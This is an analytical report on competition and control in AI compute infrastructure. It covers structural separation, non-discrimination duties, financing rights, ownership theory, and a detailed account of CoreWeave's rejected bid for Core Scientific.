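Structural separation forbids a company from operating in two related lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped US railroads from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they would not favor their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications. They like the simplicity of such rules, because officials only have to check whether a firm owns a business in the forbidden line. Vipra and Myers West would also separate cloud computing from chips, but Narechania and Sitaraman would not do so yet, because they think integration there may have benefits.

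If Kestrel buys another neocloud, none of these rules applies because both firms are in the same line of business. If Kestrel buys Millrace, its landlord, a rule that separates clouds from models still would not cover the deal. The AI Now Institute's toolkit suggests that structural separation could also stop "Big Tech" companies from owning data centers, which is closer to covering this deal, but Kestrel is not Big Tech. A general ban on operators owning their buildings would cover it and keep Millrace's space open to other neoclouds. But it would also stop neoclouds from building their own data centers, which is one of the main ways to add capacity.

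Non-discrimination rules let a company own what it likes but require it to accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and charge them equal, published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider these rules harder to enforce than separation, because regulators have to examine individual prices and refusals, and customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. They think the rules are still needed because even a separated company can pick and choose its customers. For a merger between neoclouds, this remedy fits best because it limits what the merged firm can do with its position.

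It would be awkward to apply, though. Railroads could publish a price per ton, whereas neoclouds negotiate large contracts one at a time, years ahead. And when every cluster is full, equal treatment requires a queue, a lottery or an auction, and an auction would give the chips to the richest lab.

A duty to serve everyone is compatible with a duty to turn away suspicious customers if the law lists the grounds for refusal and allows no others. Ramzanali proposes both duties in one package of federal legislation, along with structural separation and easier transfer of data between clouds. With such a list, Kestrel would have to refuse a sanctioned buyer but could not refuse Orrery on the ground that one of Kestrel's shareholders had a rival lab. The list would also keep the choice of customers out of providers' hands, as Sastry and colleagues wanted.

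The other major proposal is public compute, either a government-run cloud that competes with private ones or a cooperative that its users own. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and the government. They worry that the planned US National AI Research Resource, meant to give academics access to compute, could become a contract to buy capacity from the existing oligopoly.

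Scale is the main problem. Vipra and Myers West contrast Britain's plan to spend £100 million on chips with the $35 billion Amazon announced for data centers in Virginia alone. At CoreWeave's average revenue per megawatt, a public body would pay roughly $900 million a year to rent one 100 MW cluster. A much smaller public cloud could still help researchers who, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes, can't reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the most advanced models. But it would do little for Orrery after a merger. Governments might do more for competition through their existing purchases and subsidies. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that support for dominant firms entrenches them, while support for smaller ones can create rivals. Backing a neocloud as a national champion, as Cochrane says governments are doing, could have either effect, depending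 on whether the champion's main rivals are hyperscalers or other neoclouds.

Vipra and Myers West also want competition authorities to step in early against mergers. Sharma would go further and unwind the minority stakes that AI companies hold in one another, which in Sharma's view create the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation. Unwinding those stakes would not affect a lender or guarantor that has a say over Kestrel's customers but owns no shares in Kestrel. A non-discrimination duty on Kestrel would cover Kestrel's own refusals, but a veto written into the financing could still keep Orrery out unless the duty also bound the lender or guarantor.

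## The case that leases and guarantees matter more than mergers

A lender's veto over Kestrel's customers would not appear in any list of mergers. Kestrel, Millrace and Orrery would remain separate companies with the same market shares, yet a bank or guarantor would have a say over who uses 100 MW of chips. Some critics of the technology industry, and some of the lawyers who advise it, think much of the control over AI now changes hands in this way. If they are right, both supporters and opponents of consolidation are wrong to focus on the number of operators.

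A company can gain such a say through a long lease, a minority stake (a shareholding of less than half), a technology license, an agreement that reserves capacity, or credit support, such as a guarantor's promise to pay Kestrel's rent. That promise also helps the landlord raise money because, as the newsletter writer measuredai explains in *Neoclouds*, the landlord borrows against the guarantee rather than the tenant's credit.

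Investors want some control in return for their money. The law firm BCLP, in *Keep the Infra in AI Infra*, lists "enforceable control rights" among the features of the strongest deals to finance computing.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version concerns AI companies and chip designers rather than buildings. In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the two US antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), about "reverse acqui-hires". In these deals a large company hires a smaller one's leading people and either licenses its technology or buys a minority stake, without taking it over. The senators wrote that three recent deals "function as de facto mergers". Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google had licensed the technology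 of Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and hired its founders. Nvidia had agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive license from Groq, which designs inference chips, and hired its founder.

Scale AI is the best evidence for the senators' phrase. Meta had not bought a majority of the company, but Warren and colleagues report that many customers, including Google, the largest, cut ties because they now saw Scale AI as part of Meta.

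Groq is harder to classify. In a second letter, to Nvidia's chief executive, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They pointed out that OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after the deal, and that OpenAI then agreed to buy 3 GW of inference capacity from Nvidia. A reply from the law firm HSF Kramer, *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), stresses that Groq is still independent and free to license the same technology to others (HSR is the US law on reporting large mergers in advance). The Indian Express reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust review. It also reports that Groq still sells cloud services and announced in August that it was raising $350 million. Nvidia planned to invest in that round.

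None of these deals is a data center lease, so the senators' letters support the general idea but don't directly address neoclouds. Antitrust lawyers' publications are more relevant. Mogin Law's *A.I. Deals Continue Focus on Much Needed Infrastructure* points to the firm's running list of hundreds of AI deals. Elsewhere, the firm explains that it tracks infrastructure commitments, licenses and minority investments because a network of contracts can give a company strategic control without an acquisition. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* lists "structured capacity arrangements" in data centers and GPUs among the important AI deals that are not traditional mergers. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* advises buyers to look at exclusivity, cloud commitments and access to GPUs as well as market share, because antitrust authorities now do.

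The firmest official evidence is about hyperscalers and AI developers. The FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The staff cautioned that their findings might not apply to other partnerships.

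Shishene Jing, who worked on the study, argues that cloud companies can reshape a market without a merger by combining financing with exclusivity. Jing says this shuts out smaller rivals such as the neocloud CoreWeave, which may offer an equally good service but lack the capital for such deals. Jing also worries about a supplier's hold over its customer, citing Anthropic's $45 billion agreement to buy compute from SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer. SpaceX could let service deteriorate or change its prices at a bad moment, and that possibility alone might make Anthropic act more cautiously. Jing concedes that there is no public evidence that Nvidia favors the companies it invests in when it allocates chips.

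Others look at Nvidia's influence over the neoclouds. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, counts 283 funding rounds that Nvidia joined from 2021 to 2025, and notes that in 2026 Nvidia announced an investment of up to $2.1 billion in the former miner IREN. SOMO cites the researcher Cecilia Rikap's view that corporate power in AI extends well beyond ownership. The investor Clark Tang goes further and describes Nvidia and the neoclouds as a "synthetic hyperscaler". According to TechSpot's account of the theory, Nvidia supplies neoclouds with operating software and building designs and arranges outside capital for them, while they own the sites and deal with the customers. TechSpot warns that Tang almost certainly has a stake in Nvidia, and that the financing agreements behind the theory were still memorandums of understanding with no disclosed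 commitments.

Software, blueprints and introductions to lenders make Nvidia important to a neocloud. They do not by themselves let Nvidia turn Orrery away.

### Four questions to ask of a contract

Any large supplier could be said to have influence, so the argument needs a stricter test. Whatever it owns, a company has some control over a cluster if it can refuse a customer, switch the cluster off, block a sale, or take over the capacity when a party defaults.

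A right to refuse customers may look like ordinary credit policy. If Kestrel's loan agreement requires every large customer to have a strong credit rating, it excludes most young AI labs without naming them. The ability to switch off service is partly physical. Millrace could cut power to the whole building in minutes, though its lease probably allows that only in an emergency or when the tenant stops paying. Unlike Kestrel, it can't cut off one customer and spare the rest. Rights to block a sale include a landlord's right to approve a new tenant and a lender's claim on the chips. Whoever holds one of these rights may also be able to stop Kestrel from merging, so contracts partly determine which mergers happen.

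The rights covered by the fourth question may give a company no power until something goes wrong. Suppose Kestrel's lenders must approve any customer that replaces Orrery, Millrace must approve any transfer of the lease, and the guarantor may take over the lease if Kestrel stops paying rent. Who has control then depends on whether Kestrel is solvent.

| | While everyone pays | If Kestrel defaults on its loan and its rent |
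| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a customer | Kestrel, and the lenders if Orrery leaves | The lenders for the chips, the guarantor for the space |
| Switch the cluster off | Kestrel | The lenders' new operator, or the guarantor as the new tenant |
| Block a sale | The lenders for the chips, Millrace for the lease | The same companies |
| Take over the capacity | Nobody | The lenders for the chips, the guarantor for the space |

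The guarantor has no control while Kestrel pays, unless it negotiated a veto when it gave the guarantee. It gains a lot of control after a default, because the lenders own 700 racks in a building that the guarantor now rents. Moving the racks would cost the lenders about $77 million in revenue for each month of downtime, so they might pay far more than the ordinary $12 million monthly rent to stay. The guarantor might instead want the hall for its own chips. Careful lenders would try to settle these terms before lending.

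### What an owner can decide

The opposing case is that a contract settles only what it covers, and the owner of the asset decides everything else. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) builds an economic theory of the firm on this difference. Specific rights are those a contract spells out. Residual rights cover whatever it leaves open, and owning an asset means holding its residual rights. For example, suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one.

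Nobody can foresee everything that will happen during a 15-year lease, and writing terms for every possibility would cost too much. Suppose in year four Kestrel wants to replace its racks with the next generation, which draw much more power and need better cooling. The lease doesn't cover a cooling upgrade, so Millrace decides whether to install one. The upgrade would cost Millrace $40 million and be worth $100 million to Kestrel. If the two split the $60 million gain equally, Kestrel pays Millrace $70 million. If Kestrel had bought Millrace, the upgrade would have cost it $40 million.

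In Grossman and Hart's model the upgrade happens in both cases, because the parties know the same facts and can renegotiate freely. Ownership changes how they divide the gain, and therefore what they are willing to spend beforehand. Suppose Kestrel could spend $40 million in year one on preparations that are useful only at this site and would add $60 million to the later gain. As a tenant it expects to keep half of that, $30 million, so it wouldn't make the investment, but as the owner it would. If Kestrel buys Millrace, however, Millrace's managers lose their residual rights and have less reason to make improvements. A merger makes sense only if the gain from Kestrel's added investment outweighs the loss from Millrace's reduced investment.

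The theory allows for limits on ownership. Grossman and Hart note that a firm may be unable to sell a machine without its lenders' permission. The more rights Kestrel signs away, the less its ownership of the chips is worth, so the disagreement is about how much the contracts leave open.

They can expire well before the chips stop being useful. TechSpot reports that CoreWeave has rented out six-year-old Nvidia A100 chips through 2029. If Kestrel's chips last that long, they will still be usable after Orrery's five-year contract ends, and once Kestrel has repaid its loan it can choose the next customer alone. Antitrust lawyers also encourage companies to limit such rights. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, one recommends restricting exclusivity by duration, product and type of customer.

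Ownership may also matter for public oversight. Grossman and Hart mostly assume that owning a company gives the owner no extra information, because a separate company can agree to any audit that a parent could carry out on a subsidiary. They add that a right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. Suppose officials tell Kestrel to check its customers' reported usage against the building's power meters, but its lease gives it no access to the meters. Millrace could refuse access or charge for it. Either a merger or an added lease clause would remove that obstacle.

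### When the parties rewrite the contract

The best-documented case of possible control without an acquisition offers evidence for both sides. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier, but it couldn't appoint a director. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, it gave Microsoft no advance notice. Altman returned four days later, and the CMA opened its investigation partly because Microsoft might have helped to reinstate him.

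The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. An important reason was that the two companies had loosened Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025. Microsoft now had only a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply OpenAI, for most new capacity. The law firm Macfarlanes writes in *Open and shut* that the looser terms may reduce Microsoft's ability to pressure OpenAI through its compute supply.

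So a competition authority treated the supply of compute as a possible source of control, which fits the contract view. But Microsoft's rights under the agreement it signed in 2023 were easier to lose than an owner's would have been. The agreement was to run until 2030, yet the parties changed one of its most important terms after two years.

OpenAI was an unusually strong customer, however, and Jing writes that it had threatened antitrust action over its cloud commitments. A neocloud short of cash would probably come out of a renegotiation with tighter terms. In one quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had an operating loss of only $49 million but paid $640 million in interest, according to TechSpot. A company in that position that needed more time to pay would have to offer its lenders something, and it could give them a veto over its customers without spending any cash upfront.

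Outsiders often can't tell who has gained what, so the four questions can be hard to answer even when one party is a listed company like Microsoft. The CMA's decision records that Microsoft has a further right connected with OpenAI's governance, but the published version leaves out what it is, for commercial confidentiality. The FTC also redacted parts of its discussion of control rights.

Even complete contracts might not show whether Orrery is safe, because Grossman and Hart's model has two firms and Orrery would be a third. Suppose the guarantor has its own AI lab and would gain $50 million from keeping Orrery off the cluster, while Kestrel would lose $20 million by taking its next-best customer. A guarantor with a veto could refuse to let Orrery in. Without a veto, it could pay Kestrel $30 million to choose another customer, and both would come out ahead. If it owned Kestrel, it could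 order Kestrel to turn Orrery away. Orrery loses the cluster in all three cases. The veto still matters, because real bargaining is slower and legally riskier than this, and an antitrust authority would probably find a $30 million payment more easily than a withheld consent. But a guarantor with no competing lab would have little reason to use a veto against Orrery.

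## What CoreWeave's rejected bid for Core Scientific would have changed

CoreWeave was already Core Scientific's biggest tenant when it tried to buy the company. It held long leases on about 65 percent of the power at Core Scientific's sites and was paying for most of the work of converting those sites. In July 2025 it offered to buy Core Scientific with its own shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October. The two firms remained landlord and tenant, which allows a comparison between what CoreWeave already had through its leases and what it would have gained as owner.

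### The first offer, in 2024

Core Scientific went public through a $4.3 billion merger with a blank-check company, a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. It became the largest listed bitcoin miner by computing power, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The merger's backers later agreed to pay $14.75 million to settle claims that they deceived investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Blank-Check Deal Backers Settle Court Challenge* (2025). Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024 and turned toward AI.

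In June 2024, Core Scientific signed a series of 12-year contracts to host CoreWeave's chips, starting with about 200 MW. It expected more than $3.5 billion in revenue from them (Core Scientific, 2024). Right after the signing, CoreWeave offered to buy the company for $5.75 a share in cash, or about $1 billion in total and roughly $1.5 billion including debt. Core Scientific's board refused, saying the offer significantly undervalued the company.

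Core Scientific's shareholders soon gained from the refusal. CoreWeave exercised options on more space in June, August and October 2024, and added another 70 MW at Denton, Texas, in February 2025. Each lease gave Core Scientific more guaranteed income, which raised the price of the company CoreWeave wanted to buy. On June 25, 2025, the last trading day before the Wall Street Journal reported that the two were in talks, Core Scientific's shares stood at $12.30, more than double the 2024 cash offer. Shareholders therefore had some reason to think that they would also gain from a second refusal.

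### The second offer, in CoreWeave shares

CoreWeave's stock market listing in March 2025 made it easier to pay with its own shares. Core Scientific (2025) described the negotiations to its shareholders in a presentation that October. CoreWeave opened in early June with 0.092 of a CoreWeave share for each Core Scientific share. That was barely a premium, since a Core Scientific share had traded at an average of 0.0893 of a CoreWeave share from CoreWeave's listing to June 25. CoreWeave raised the offer to 0.122 on June 26 and to 0.1235 the next day, and called that final. It would not include any cash or fix the offer's value in dollars.

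The companies announced the merger on July 7. CoreWeave (2025) valued it at about $9.0 billion. That figure includes shares that Core Scientific might still have to issue, for example to holders of warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Core Scientific's shareholders would have owned 8.9 percent of the combined company.

The board unanimously backed the deal, arguing mainly that the alternative was risky. Under the existing leases, CoreWeave funded most of the conversion. It advanced up to $1.5 million per megawatt, about $750 million in all, and recovered the money through discounts of up to half on its monthly fees. It also bought the remaining equipment itself. Core Scientific's net cost for the capacity was only about $100 million.

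The board expected no other tenant to be as generous as CoreWeave. It estimated that developing the sites CoreWeave had not leased would cost $11.9 million per megawatt, or $7.3 billion over eight years. Core Scientific would have to spend $5.7 billion of that by the end of 2028, more than its entire market value before news of the talks leaked. It would also have to spend much of the money before signing a tenant, and lenders charge a lot, if they lend at all, without contracted rent to back the loan.

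The other problem was that Core Scientific depended on one customer. It expected CoreWeave to provide about 76 percent of its revenue in 2026 and about 95 percent of its hosting revenue. By one of its financial advisers' estimates, contracts with CoreWeave made up between half and nearly three-quarters of what the company was worth on its own.

That dependence also put off other buyers. The board told shareholders that a rival bid was unlikely because CoreWeave had already reserved most of the space, which left little for a hyperscaler that wanted the sites for its own machines. The board had an interest in making this point, since it was asking shareholders to accept the only bid, but no one else had come forward since CoreWeave's first offer in June 2024. CoreWeave's leases may have given it no formal right to block a sale, but by the board's account they deterred other bidders almost as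 well as such a right would have, and CoreWeave paid nothing for this beyond the rent.

### Why CoreWeave wanted to own the buildings

CoreWeave expected buying Core Scientific to save it more than $10 billion in rent over 12 years. It expected its total savings, including rent, to reach $500 million a year by the end of 2027.

The roughly $10 billion in rent that CoreWeave would have avoided was worth about $6 billion in present value at a discount rate of 9 percent, which is roughly what Burch and Margulies say the leading neoclouds pay to borrow. Core Scientific projected that the payments would reach $699 million in 2026 and $850 million a year from 2027 to 2030, then stay a little above $820 million until 2037. As the owner, CoreWeave would also have had to run and maintain the buildings, which presumably explains why it expected to save only $500 million a year when it would stop paying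 $850 million in rent.

Much of this saving would have come from Core Scientific's own shareholders, whose company received the rent. The board told them they would "share in the benefit" of ending the payments, but they would have given up all of the rent in return for 8.9 percent of a much larger company that no longer had to pay it.

Cheaper borrowing would have benefited both companies. CoreWeave had committed nearly $5 billion to fitting out Core Scientific's sites. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that owning the sites could cut the interest rate on that spending by several percentage points (CoreWeave, 2025). A cut of three percentage points would save about $150 million a year. Lenders presumably charge an owner less than a tenant because they can take over the owner's building after a default.

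The merger would also have given CoreWeave much more electrical capacity. CoreWeave already leased about 840 MW of Core Scientific's gross capacity. In its investor slides, CoreWeave (2025) counted another 500 MW at mining sites and more than 1 GW of possible expansion, including at least 700 MW at sites where it was already a tenant. If all of that could be developed, CoreWeave would have gone from renting 840 MW to owning more than 2 GW.

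Intrator said that CoreWeave did not want to expand in cryptocurrency. It would convert the mines to AI and sell any that were too expensive to convert or in the wrong place. He thought conversion would be cheaper than building on empty land, though perhaps slightly more expensive than the earlier conversions. An analyst on the call put the cost of those at $5 million to $8 million per megawatt and said that other companies were facing $11 million to $13 million.

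### How a fixed exchange ratio works

CoreWeave's offer had a fixed exchange ratio, so Core Scientific's shareholders would have received 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each share they held, whatever happened to CoreWeave's share price. When the companies signed, CoreWeave's shares were at $165.18, which made the offer worth $20.40 per Core Scientific share. If CoreWeave's share price had fallen by 10% before the merger closed, the value of the offer would also have fallen by 10%.

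Companies can limit this risk with a collar, which adjusts the exchange ratio to hold the offer's value steady while the buyer's share price stays within a set range. Suppose the companies had agreed to hold the offer at $20.40 as long as CoreWeave traded between $140 and $190. Each Core Scientific share would be exchanged for 0.1457 of a CoreWeave share at $140 and 0.1074 at $190. The ratio stops adjusting outside the range, so the offer's value again moves with the buyer's share price.

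| CoreWeave's share price | Fixed ratio of 0.1235 | Invented collar, $140 to $190 | Fixed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $130.47 | $16.11 | $19.01 | $20.40 |
| $165.18 | $20.40 | $20.40 | $20.40 |
| $210.00 | $25.94 | $22.55 | $20.40 |

A buyer may prefer a fixed ratio because it knows in advance how many shares it will have to issue. With a fixed value, a fall in CoreWeave's share price would have forced it to give up a larger stake in the company. Core Scientific's board accepted the fixed ratio and told shareholders that only 2 percent of comparable all-stock deals since 2004 had included a collar. It also pointed out that the fixed ratio let them profit if CoreWeave's shares rose.

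CoreWeave's shares had fallen to $130.47 by October 30, the day of the vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025). At that price, the offer was worth $16.11 per Core Scientific share, while Core Scientific's shares traded at $22.02. Accepting the exchange at those prices would have cost shareholders $5.91 a share, or about $1.8 billion across the 307 million shares outstanding.

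Those prices already reflect the result. Core Scientific rose 6 percent after the vote and CoreWeave fell 6.8 percent, which implies earlier prices of roughly $20.80 and $140. At those prices, the offer was worth about $17.30 per Core Scientific share, still $3.50 below the market price. A takeover target usually trades slightly below the offer because the deal might fall through. When it trades well above the offer, investors expect the deal to fail or the buyer to pay more.

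The fall in CoreWeave's share price caused most, but not all, of the gap between the value of its bid and Core Scientific's market price. Even a guaranteed $20.40 a share would have been slightly below Core Scientific's price before the vote. Its shares had risen about 69 percent since June 25, as demand for AI data centers grew and some investors may have hoped for a better bid. The collar in the table would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

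The exchange would have given Core Scientific's shareholders more than their shares were worth only when a CoreWeave share cost more than 8.1 times as much as a Core Scientific share. It cost about 13 times as much just before the talks leaked, and 5.9 times as much on the day of the vote.

### The case against, and the vote

The board described the exchange ratio of 0.1235 as a 71 percent premium, based on the average ratio between the two share prices over the ten trading days before the leak. This was the highest premium among the five comparisons in its own presentation. Measured against the 30-day average, the premium was 37 percent. The ten-day figure was higher because CoreWeave's shares had been unusually expensive relative to Core Scientific's during those days.

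Two Seas Capital, an investment firm and Core Scientific shareholder, led the campaign against the deal. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that opponents thought the offer undervalued the company's recovery and its prospects in AI hosting, and disliked the exposure to CoreWeave's volatile share price. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, also recommended rejection. ISS argued that Core Scientific was doing well enough to remain independent.

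CoreWeave replied by repeating the arguments of Core Scientific's board. In a letter to Core Scientific's shareholders, Intrator (2025) urged them to think objectively about the risks of the standalone plan, which they would bear if they rejected the offer. On October 7 CoreWeave repeated that it would not raise its offer. The board cited stock analysts whose average price target for CoreWeave's shares was $152. But at that price the offer would have been worth $18.77 per share, about $2 less than Core Scientific's shares were trading at before the vote.

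The merger needed approval from holders of a majority of outstanding shares. Two Seas' lawyers later put support at 6.8 percent. The official count in Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2025) supports that figure, though the percentage depends on the denominator.

| | Shares | Part of all shares | Part of shares at the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For | 20,752,327 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Against | 203,451,498 | 66.2% | 82.8% |
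| Abstained | 21,588,639 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Did not take part | 61,562,729 | 20.0% | |

The lawyers chose the lowest available percentage, but it was also the one the merger agreement made relevant. Under this rule, abstentions and unreturned ballots count against the deal. Even if everyone who abstained or stayed away had voted yes, the deal would still have failed, with only 34 percent.

Shareholders also cast a nonbinding vote on the payments the merger would have triggered for Core Scientific's executives. Only about 4 percent of the shares at the meeting supported the payments.

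### After the vote

Core Scientific ended the agreement the same day. According to StorageNewsletter (2025), Intrator said the commercial partnership would continue and CoreWeave would still make acquisitions when the opportunity arose. Neither company had an obvious reason to punish the other, because CoreWeave needed the data halls it was waiting for and Core Scientific needed the rent.

Core Scientific (2026) reports that it was billing for 485 MW at the end of September 2026, up from 395 MW three months earlier. It was close to finishing the work under its first hosting agreement, which is with CoreWeave, so nearly all of the 485 MW is presumably CoreWeave's. Core Scientific expects this capacity to bring in over $700 million a year, or about $1.4 million per megawatt, the same rate as in the original contracts.

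Mining is now a small part of Core Scientific's business. Hosting brought in $15 million of the company's $81 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and $215 million of $233 million a year later. Its digital asset holdings fell from $222 million at the end of 2025 to less than $3 million, and it plans to convert its remaining mines to hosting as circumstances allow.

The board had worried most about finding another tenant and the money to build for one. Since the vote, Core Scientific has signed a 530 MW agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, with another 1.9 GW reserved. This is presumably the second hosting agreement that Core Scientific says it is now building for at five campuses. The company has also added sites, including the one at Muskogee.

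Core Scientific also raised the money, mostly as debt. Its long-term debt rose from $1.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $4.3 billion in September 2026, and it spent about $1.8 billion on construction, equipment and land in the six months to September. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.1 billion, but they included about the same amount for warrants, which the company can largely settle by issuing shares. The warrants also explain why it reported a $1.2 billion loss in one quarter and a $1.2 billion profit in the next. When the share price rises, the warrants become more valuable and the company records a loss, so its shares must have risen in the spring of 2026 and fallen back in the summer.

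So far the standalone plan has gone better than the board feared. Core Scientific found a large customer and willing lenders. Whether its shareholders came out ahead depends on the two companies' share prices on the day they sell. The risk that Core Scientific would build expensive halls and have trouble filling them now looks smaller, but the company has taken on heavy debt, and most of the AMD capacity is not yet earning revenue.

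Core Scientific has gone from relying mainly on CoreWeave to relying on both CoreWeave and AMD. If the figures count power in the same way, CoreWeave's 590 MW and AMD's 530 MW make up nearly all of the hosting capacity that Core Scientific has leased, with CoreWeave taking slightly more than half. If AMD also leases the 1.9 GW it has reserved, it would have about 80 percent of the leased capacity, and Core Scientific would again rely mainly on one customer.

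### What ownership would have added

As a tenant, CoreWeave already decided who could use the chips in its halls, and Core Scientific had no say. The merger would not have changed that. It would mainly have given CoreWeave control over the space it had not leased and the decisions its leases did not cover.

| Decision | After the rejected bid | If the merger had closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who rents the chips in CoreWeave's halls | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
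| Who gets the mining sites and spare power | Core Scientific | CoreWeave |
| Whether to make changes that the lease does not cover | Core Scientific | CoreWeave |
| Who can borrow against the land and buildings | Core Scientific | CoreWeave |
| Who gets CoreWeave's halls after the leases and any extension | Core Scientific | CoreWeave |

This is close to what Grossman and Hart's theory predicts. CoreWeave had bought specific rights and paid for much of the equipment, while Core Scientific kept any rights the contracts didn't specify. Intrator told investors that the purchase would give CoreWeave direct control over the design of new halls and let it repurpose existing ones. A tenant can ask for these changes but may have to pay for each one.

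Core Scientific relied on CoreWeave for revenue, but CoreWeave also relied on Core Scientific, whose 590 MW made up roughly a quarter of the 2.2 GW that CoreWeave had under contract in August 2025. CoreWeave could have seriously damaged Core Scientific by refusing to pay, but it would have had to give up halls it had promised to its own customers. Buying the company would have ended this mutual dependence by making CoreWeave its own landlord.

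The merger would have changed very little for a government that wanted to know who uses large numbers of chips in the halls CoreWeave already rented, because an order to report customers would have gone to CoreWeave either way. The number of neoclouds would have stayed the same, so regulators would have seen none of the savings that supporters of consolidation expect from having fewer operators. One small advantage is that a single company would have held both the customer records and the power meters, making it easier to check one against the other.

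The effect on other customers would have been larger. The merger would have given CoreWeave control of the 500 MW of mining capacity and the room for expansion, and it could have kept all of it for itself. Because shareholders refused, Core Scientific was free to lease to AMD, and the new halls will presumably hold AMD's chips. AI developers may therefore get a source of computing that depends on neither CoreWeave as landlord nor Nvidia as chip supplier. How much this helps them depends on who runs the chips, and AMD could still choose CoreWeave.

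The case supports the view that contracts matter more than mergers for capacity a tenant has already leased, but counts against it for unleased capacity. CoreWeave's leases gave it most of the control it could use in 2025, but no claim on the rest of Core Scientific's power, which went to a customer the merger might well have shut out.

These changes had little to do with the vote. The objections that SiliconANGLE describes were about valuation, the form of payment and the risk in CoreWeave's shares. The US antitrust waiting period had expired in August without stopping the deal, and the AI developers who would use the sites had no vote. Shareholders who wanted a better price kept Core Scientific independent, and they would probably have accepted a higher offer. At the prices on the day of the vote, CoreWeave would have needed an exchange ratio of about 0.169 to match Core Scientific's share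 price, which would have meant issuing roughly $2.6 billion more of its own shares. A recovery in CoreWeave's shares could also have closed the gap. Before the vote, when Core Scientific was trading at about $20.80, the original offer would have matched that price if CoreWeave's shares had been at about $168, only $3 above their July price.

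## Whether the number of operators is falling

Nearly all the purchases that neoclouds and former crypto miners announced in 2025 and 2026 left the number of neoclouds unchanged, as CoreWeave's bid for its landlord would have. The buyers mostly acquired software companies and sites with power. Few deals joined two firms that both ran AI chips, and in most of those the buyer had recently entered the business.

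The table sorts the main purchases up to early December 2026 by the four kinds of consolidation. Purchases of software firms count as vertical mergers because operators or their customers use the software. Deals by buyers from outside the industry appear under the closest kind.

| Kind | Date | Deal | Price | AI chip operators removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal | 2025 | Voltage Park buys TensorDock | Undisclosed | 1 at most |
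| Horizontal | November 2025 (agreed) | Rumble buys Northern Data | Rumble shares | 0 |
| Horizontal | February 2026 | Radiant merges with Ori | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Horizontal | February 2026 (agreed) | Submer buys Radian Arc | Undisclosed | 1 |
| Vertical | 2025 | CoreWeave buys Weights & Biases | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Vertical | 2025 | Hypertec Cloud buys 5C Data Centers | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Vertical | January 2026 | Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park | Combined firm worth over $2.5 billion | 0 |
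| Vertical | May 2026 | IREN buys Mirantis | $625 million in shares | 0 |
| Vertical | July 2026 (agreed) | Nscale buys Anyscale | About $1.65 billion | 0 |
| Vertical | 2026 | Nebius buys Inferize | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Sites | March 2026 (agreed) | Nscale buys AIPCorp | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Sites | May 2026 | IREN buys Nostrum | Undisclosed | 0 |
| Sites | June 2026 | AiOnX buys a stake in Genesis Digital Assets | $500 million | 0 |
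| Sites | August 2026 | Core Scientific buys the Muskogee site | $444.3 million | 0 |
| Sites | September 2026 (won auction) | Hut 8 buys Poolin's Texas sites | $140 million bid, later up to $180 million | 0 |
| Contract | December 2026 | Hut 8 pays American Bitcoin to clear mining sites | Up to $460 million | 0 |

These 16 deals removed two operators at most. TensorDock may not count, since Data Center Dynamics describes it as a marketplace for GPU computing. Radian Arc does count, since Submer (2026) reports that it had thousands of GPUs serving more than 70 telecom and other customers. But its buyer, Submer, a company known for liquid cooling, had opened its own GPU cloud only weeks earlier, so the number of operators ended up the same as at the start of the year.

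Small private firms can merge or close without a press release, so the true number of exits is probably higher.

### Buying software to stand out

Neoclouds buy software to give customers a reason to choose them over other sellers of bare-metal computing. ABI Research thinks most of them could not realistically develop it all themselves. Weights & Biases makes tools for tracking training runs. Mirantis, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Acquisition That Defines the Neocloud Category*, makes software for managing Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. Anyscale's founders created Ray, a free program that spreads an AI job over thousands of GPUs. Nscale did not disclose what it would pay for Anyscale, but Dina (2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*) cites a Bloomberg figure of about $1.65bn and reports that the deal is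 due to close in the second half of 2026.

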